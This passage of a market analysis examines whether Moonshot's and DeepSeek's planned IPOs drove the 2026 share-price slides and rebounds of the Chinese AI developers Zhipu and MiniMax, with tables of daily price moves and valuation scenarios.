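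The market's decline explains less of MiniMax's fall. The shares had already lost 83% by 13 July, only a few weeks after the STAR 50 began to slump.

Young, loss-making companies usually fall further than an index when investors become cautious, so comparing their falls directly with the index's probably understates the market's effect. If both shares typically moved twice as far as the STAR 50, the index's slump would account for most of Zhipu's fall. There is no good measure of this sensitivity, because the shares had traded for less than ten months and had tiny floats for most of that time.

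Some of the pressure on the market in June came from new American listings. On 4 June the broker SPDB International described money moving towards very large IPOs, and SpaceX went public on 12 June. SpaceX is a poor substitute for Zhipu, but a global fund has to raise cash to buy either. Ten days after SpaceX's IPO, Zhipu's shares had nearly tripled, so any money the IPO drew away was small compared with what a successful model could bring in.

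### How the shares moved on days of listing news

If the expected listings seriously hurt MiniMax and Zhipu shares, both should have fallen more than the market on days when investors learned more about the listings. The table compares those days with days when other news came out. A dash means that coverage of that day did not report the price move.

| Date | News | Hang Seng Tech | Zhipu | MiniMax |
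|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Listing news** | | | | |
| 17 July | DeepSeek's IPO plan; Kimi K3 out the day before | −4.37% | −28.49% | −15.63% |
| 20 July | Moonshot's IPO plan; Kimi halts new subscriptions | +2.79% | −19.56% | down over 10% |
| 3 September | Moonshot's confidential filing | – | – | – |
| 10 September | Moonshot considers Shanghai | – | – | – |
| 7 October | Moonshot expected in first quarter of 2027 | – | – | – |
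| **Other news** | | | | |
| 24 April | DeepSeek releases V4 Preview | – | down over 9% | down over 9% |
| 1 June | MiniMax launches M3 | – | – | down over 15% |
| 8 July | Zhipu's lock-up ends | – | up over 13% | up nearly 12% |
| 9 July | MiniMax's lock-up ends | – | – | −17.98% |
| 10 July | Second day after MiniMax's lock-up | −0.21% | down over 19% | −9.68% |
| 21 July | Chip shares rally | +1.32% | up nearly 37% | up over 15% |
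| 15 October | DeepSeek outage, interest rates | – | down over 10% in trading | down over 10% in trading |
| 22 October | Price war, weak market | down over 4% in the morning | −7.1% | down over 7% at its low |
| About 26 October | Moonshot presents Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | sharp fall | sharp fall |

Share prices on 17 and 20 July appear at first to strongly support the listing explanation. On 17 July, Zhipu did 24 percentage points worse than the index, based on closing figures from 金融界. The next trading day, 20 July, was more striking because the Hang Seng Index recovered, rising 2.36%, while both shares fell. Zhipu fell 19.56%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股收盘，恒生指数收涨2.36%* (2026). MiniMax's fall is reported in 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指涨2.36% 阿里巴巴、腾讯、美团均涨超3%* (2026).

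The release of Kimi K3 makes it hard to attribute the fall to the expected listings. 17 July was the first trading day in Hong Kong after the release, and Gordon, writing that day, linked Zhipu's plunge to the model and not to any IPO. The chipmaker TSMC fell 7%, and SoftBank, which many investors treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%. A strong Chinese model might give investors a reason to sell TSMC if it suggests that developers need fewer expensive chips, whereas a DeepSeek listing in Shanghai would not. However, Gordon notes that chip shares had been falling before K3 appeared.

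K3 also directly threatened Zhipu's claim to be China's nearest equivalent to Anthropic. Moonshot charged US$15 per million output tokens for it, far more than the US$0.87 for DeepSeek's V4 but less than the US$50 for Claude Fable 5. Zhipu's investors had reason to worry that customers would pay more for a better Chinese model.

Trading on 20 July does not separate the two causes either. Over the weekend, investors had learned from PEdaily that Moonshot was preparing an IPO and that K3 had attracted more customers than Moonshot could serve, and both were reasons to sell Zhipu shares. The two are also connected, since K3's success made a large IPO more likely and Moonshot's shares more desirable.

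Zhipu also fell sharply in July without any news of a rival's listing, so a single fall is weak evidence that such news was the cause. On 10 July it lost more than 19% while the index hardly moved, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指涨0.6% MINIMAX跌超9%* (2026). K3 came six days later, and the first press reports with a timetable for either rival's IPO about a week later. One possible reason for the fall is that many investors had bought Zhipu and bet against MiniMax since June, and some were closing the trade. But closing it would have meant buying MiniMax shares, and MiniMax fell almost 10%.

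Zhipu's shares could rise as quickly as they fell. On 21 July they gained nearly 37%, according to 东方财富网, although DeepSeek and Moonshot had not dropped their plans to list. Over the three trading days from 17 to 21 July, Zhipu still lost about 21% and MiniMax about 13%, while the index ended almost where it had started.

The research on China's IPO suspensions suggested that Moonshot's listing might lower the two shares by 2% or 3%. The daily moves in the table are too large for a fall of that size to be visible in July.

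The table is more useful for setting an upper limit on the effect of listing news. Even if that news caused the whole loss from 17 to 21 July and K3 had no effect, removing the loss would raise Zhipu's 22 October close from HK$460.80 to about HK$585, still 80% below its high. MiniMax would have closed at about HK$184, or 86% below its high.

A more generous assumption is that the listings also caused all of Zhipu's fall between 11 September and 22 October, with none of it due to OpenAI's price cut or the slump in Shanghai. Without the listings, Zhipu's shares would then have been at about HK$1,100, still 63% below their high.

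These limits leave out selling before mid-July by investors who guessed that rivals would list, and slow selling in August, which would not show up on any particular day. The three later dates, in September and October, would make a better test than July because they are further from K3's release. But even on 7 October, investors learned of the government investigations at the same time as Moonshot's timetable.

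## November and early December 2026: a weaker market for the planned listings

MiniMax shares closed at HK$87.40 on 25 November 2026, their lowest close since the January listing. By midday on 7 December they had doubled to HK$175.20. No new report on the size, price or date of Moonshot's or DeepSeek's IPO seems to have appeared in those weeks, so both the fall and the recovery must have had other causes. Meanwhile, it had become hard to sell new shares in Hong Kong, which gave Moonshot and DeepSeek reason to worry about their planned listings there.

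### A record low and a rebound

| 2026 | MiniMax (HK$) | Zhipu (HK$) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October, close | 160.70 | 460.80 |
| 25 November, close | 87.40 | – |
| 26 November, close (worked out from the next day's gains) | 94 | 293 |
| 27 November, just before the close | 111.20 | 350.40 |
| 4 December, morning | 195.80 (high) | about 400 |
| 7 December, midday | 175.20 | – |

At their low, MiniMax shares were 47% below their offer price and 93% below their March high. 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* attributes the long slide to lock-up expiries, larger losses, tougher competition and pressure on the supply of computing power. It does not mention rivals' IPOs. Mainland investors did not cause the November part of the slide. In the three trading days to 18 November, they bought a net HK$596 million of MiniMax shares through Stock Connect, the scheme that lets them trade in Hong Kong,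 but the price still fell by a fifth. The net sellers must have been Hong Kong and foreign investors.

Forbes estimated on 20 November that the fortune of MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had shrunk from US$12.6 billion at its peak to US$959.5 million. The Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Основатель MiniMax потерял $11,6 млрд и перестал быть миллиардером* (2026) reports the estimate and adds that MiniMax had lost HK$432 billion of market value since March. That is more than the company's entire value at its March high, about HK$417 billion. Someone probably multiplied the March price by the current number of shares, including those MiniMax sold in July. Yan is probably a billionaire again, since the shares were below HK$133 when Forbes made its estimate and have risen since.

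The recovery began with a government statement on 27 November and sped up when MiniMax released its M4 model on the evening of 3 December. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as M3. The next morning MiniMax's shares rose as much as 48%, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), which noted that investors had been worried about a shortage of computing power for Chinese models. M4 addressed that worry by running on chips from Huawei and Alibaba and keeping much of its working data on ordinary storage drives instead of in high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China.

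Investors traded more than HK$14 billion of MiniMax shares on 4 December, about a quarter of the company's market value. Much of that was presumably short-term trading. *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊万, 2026) reported that the shares rose sharply on 7 December for a third day running and passed the offer price again. MiniMax also joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index that morning, so funds that track the index had to own it.

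Zhipu gained much less from M4. now.com財經's *【輪證泰度】MiniMax公布新模型M4 兩日飆逾六成* (2026) reported its shares up about 14% on the morning of 4 December, but at one point that day they were below the previous close. Investors were buying MiniMax mostly for its model, and less because their view of Chinese developers in general had changed.

### What had happened to Hong Kong's IPOs

In November the Hang Seng Index entered a bear market, having fallen more than 20% from its January high. At the end of the month, eight of the ten Hong Kong IPOs of 2026 worth more than US$1 billion were trading below their offer prices, according to China Money Network's summary of an article based on Bloomberg data. The MiniMax and Zhipu IPOs were too small to be among the ten.

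Zhongji Innolight, the largest of them, makes optical parts for data centres. Its shares had fallen about 39% since it raised US$7.8 billion, the worst performance of those named. Luxshare, an Apple supplier, was down 21%. Montage Technology, a chip designer, was the exception, up 44%.

Investors attributed the poor results to a worldwide fall in technology shares and to the year's earlier share sales, which had left less money for new ones. Companies had raised US$98.1 billion in Hong Kong through IPOs, placements and sales of large blocks of shares, the most since 2021. Alibaba alone raised US$10.2 billion in August, at least twice what Moonshot wanted to raise, and Alibaba's shares then fell 22%.

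These figures strengthen one argument against new listings, that they use up investors' money. In August another US$3 billion had looked small for the Hong Kong market, but by November investors were complaining of too many share sales. However, the money had gone to companies that had already sold shares, which did not yet include Moonshot.

Anthropic was a far larger competitor for investors' money. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company went public on 19 November with a base offering of about US$81 billion. This was more than four-fifths of everything Hong Kong companies had raised that year. Investors who had bought Zhipu in the spring as the nearest Chinese equivalent to Anthropic could now buy Anthropic itself.

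Soon after Hong Kong opened the next morning, MiniMax was down more than 10% and Zhipu more than 9%. This is the closest thing to a test of how a rival's listing affects the two shares, but it is imperfect. MiniMax had already fallen by a fifth over three days that week, before Anthropic began trading. Investors had also known about the IPO for months, so some may have sold shares earlier to pay for it.

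Competition from Anthropic for investors' money threatens DeepSeek less than Moonshot, because the STAR Market's mainland investors face limits on moving money abroad. But Shanghai had problems too. 第一财经's *港股开盘丨恒指跌0.34% MINIMAX-W涨近15%* (2026) links to a report from 18 November that several newly listed mainland companies had fallen by more than 40%. The best sign on the same page that investors still wanted some new shares is that Weiyi Zhizao (微亿智造) opened 90% above its offer price on its first day in Hong Kong, 4 December.

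### The rivals' plans, as last reported

The latest terms for Moonshot's IPO date from early October, when it hoped to raise up to US$5 billion in the first quarter of 2027. The sources for that timing warned that it could change, according to 东方财富网's *月之暗面已完成IPO前最后一轮融资 正推进明年第一季度赴港上市* (2026). The lack of news since then is only weak evidence of a delay, because a confidential application can proceed out of public view.

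Moonshot's revenue may have been much higher than the June figure of US$300 million suggested. An unnamed source in DoNews' *估值升至500亿美元，月之暗面为赴港上市“排雷”？*, published in mid-October, said its ARR passed US$1 billion in August, which would put its valuation at 50 times ARR instead of 167. But the same article cites a September Bloomberg report that Moonshot planned to raise its annualised revenue several-fold, to US$2 billion, by the end of the year. If it were already at US$1 billion, it would only have to double. *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元*, a machine-written DoNews brief, had Moonshot reaching US$1 billion only at the end of the year. The August figure could therefore be too high, or the figures could measure different things.

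Moonshot was also trying to settle a dispute with a shareholder, the software developer Recurrent.ai, before the IPO. Reuters obtained a letter from Recurrent's lawyers accusing two Moonshot executives of misleading Recurrent's investors and enriching themselves at its expense. Recurrent and some of its investors want compensation equal to 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares. Later funding rounds have diluted those shares, but at a valuation of US$50 billion the claim could still be worth billions of dollars. Moonshot declined to comment. As far as the reports show, no court has ruled on the accusations. New investors would want to know who owns that stake before they buy.

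The latest news of DeepSeek's plan dates from September, when it hired CITIC Securities, the bank that is also preparing MiniMax's Shanghai listing. It also planned to appoint its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a partner at the venture capital firm GL Ventures, according to two people with knowledge of the matter who spoke to Reuters (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO*, 2026). DeepSeek would need a finance chief to produce audited accounts, so the appointment makes the plan more credible, though it doesn't make a listing in the second quarter of 2027 any more certain. The reported valuation was still a little over US$70 billion, and nobody seems to have reported how much DeepSeek wants to raise in the IPO.

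### The cabinet's statement of 27 November

Around midday on Friday 27 November, China's cabinet promised to support share prices, which it rarely does during trading hours. Prices rose quickly, and just before the close Zhipu was up 19.6% and MiniMax 18.4%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026).

The same statement also promised closer scrutiny of IPOs and action against "pseudo-tech" companies, which present themselves as technology companies to benefit from investors' enthusiasm. Higher share prices would let a developer waiting to list sell its shares for more, but closer scrutiny could delay the listing and bring more questions from the CSRC, whose approval both Moonshot and DeepSeek need.

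Companies that have already listed could gain from both promises, since a slower queue means fewer new shares competing with theirs. But the promise of support, coming after months of heavy losses, better explains the two shares' gains of nearly 20%. Relief that rivals would be held up probably played only a small part. The statement did not suspend IPOs, and Packer and Spiegel found that even when China did so, the difference between more and less exposed shares was a fraction of a percentage point.

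Moonshot and DeepSeek are not obvious targets of a campaign against pseudo-tech. Both make models that rank among China's best, and the STAR Market's guideline for AI developers already calls for such evidence. Baichuan and 01.AI, which have given up building ever larger general models, might have more to prove.

Closer scrutiny could still be awkward for Moonshot, because a strict reviewer could ask about its move out of the Cayman Islands, its dispute with Recurrent and the data security investigation that Kitson reported in October. DeepSeek has a simpler ownership structure and a state fund among its shareholders, but it also faces an investigation, and its reported revenue figures are hard to reconcile.

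### How Zhipu's share price affects Moonshot's IPO

In the summer, investors who feared Moonshot's IPO expected it to pull Zhipu's share price down. By November, Zhipu's share price was probably affecting Moonshot's valuation more than Moonshot's IPO was affecting Zhipu. On 3 September, when China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) described Moonshot's filing, Zhipu was worth US$66 billion, so US$50 billion for Moonshot looked like a discount. At HK$350 a share, Zhipu was worth only US$20 billion to US$22 billion, depending on the number of shares.

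That was about 13 times the US$1.6 billion of annualised revenue Zhipu had reached by the end of August. A fund manager could apply the same multiple to Moonshot:

US$1 billion × 13 = US$13 billion

If Moonshot reached its reported revenue target of US$2 billion by the end of the year, Zhipu's multiple of 13 would value it at US$26 billion, about half the valuation at which private investors had just bought shares. Moonshot could argue for a higher multiple if it is growing faster than Zhipu or keeps more of each sale. But Zhipu's revenue has probably grown since August, which would make its true multiple lower than 13.

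At a lower valuation, Moonshot has to give up more of the company to raise the same amount. The table shows the stake new investors would receive.

| Moonshot's value before the IPO | Stake sold to raise US$3 billion | Stake sold to raise US$5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| US$50 billion (private round) | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| US$26 billion (Zhipu's multiple, ARR of US$2 billion) | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| US$13 billion (Zhipu's multiple, ARR of US$1 billion) | 18.8% | 27.8% |

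Moonshot could accept the lower price, raise less money or wait. Maxence Visseau, chief investment officer of Arkevium Capital in Dubai, expected every company applying to list in Hong Kong to face the same choice. "The pipeline will still be there, but the pricing won't," he said. He told Bloomberg that investors who lost money in 2026 would want bigger discounts and that some companies would rather wait. Ann Yu, who runs Jadewell Family Office in Hong Kong, had kept clients out of the city's IPOs since the summer.

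Some evidence suggests that weak share prices had already influenced Moonshot. According to the machine-written DoNews brief, Moonshot studied a second listing in Shanghai in September partly because AI shares had performed poorly in Hong Kong. China Money Network also noted that the amount Moonshot sought could change with market conditions. But no report says that Moonshot or DeepSeek has postponed its IPO because of falling share prices.

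The timing could make things worse for Moonshot. If shareholders sell heavily when Zhipu's lock-up expires in late January, Zhipu's share price could drop just as Moonshot's banks are asking investors what they would pay. MiniMax's rebound helps Moonshot, since its banks can point to a listed developer whose shares have doubled. But they would have to explain why Moonshot deserves its price when MiniMax's M4 costs customers abroad US$3.10 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what Moonshot charged for K3 in July.

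### Why the rivals may list anyway

Moonshot is going ahead mainly because it needs computing power, and it would lose revenue by turning customers away while it waited for a better share price. In September it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to run Kimi in their data centres in return for a share of the revenue. A deal would let Moonshot serve more customers without buying all the chips itself, but it would give up part of each sale and would not get computing power to train its next model.

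MiniMax's M4 adds to the pressure. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that one Huawei chip running M4 produced about three times as many tokens per second as an Nvidia GB300 running Kimi K3.1, at the same speed for each user. This suggests that MiniMax can serve a customer with less hardware than Moonshot can. It does not show that Huawei's chip is better, because the comparison mixes the effects of the model and the chip. Moonshot could respond by developing more efficient models or buying more chips.

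MiniMax also set a precedent for raising money in a falling market. *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how the company went ahead with its HK$16 billion sale of shares and bonds in July, while its shares were sliding, to pay for AI infrastructure and model development. Five months later it had M4. The funds that bought the new shares at HK$268 were still down 35% on 7 December, which gives Moonshot's investors a good reason to ask for a discount. For MiniMax, selling at a low price may well have been better than going without the money.

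DeepSeek wants to build its own data centres and buy more AI chips, and is reportedly designing a chip. *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, estimates that developing an advanced chip of this kind costs 3.5 billion to 7 billion yuan, at most about 14% of what DeepSeek raised in June. Data centres and mass production would cost far more. Even so, DeepSeek can wait longer to list than a company without that money. Most of its outside investors cannot sell until 2031 anyway. Liang, who by Bloomberg's estimate still owned about 78% after the June round, can decide on a delay almost alone.
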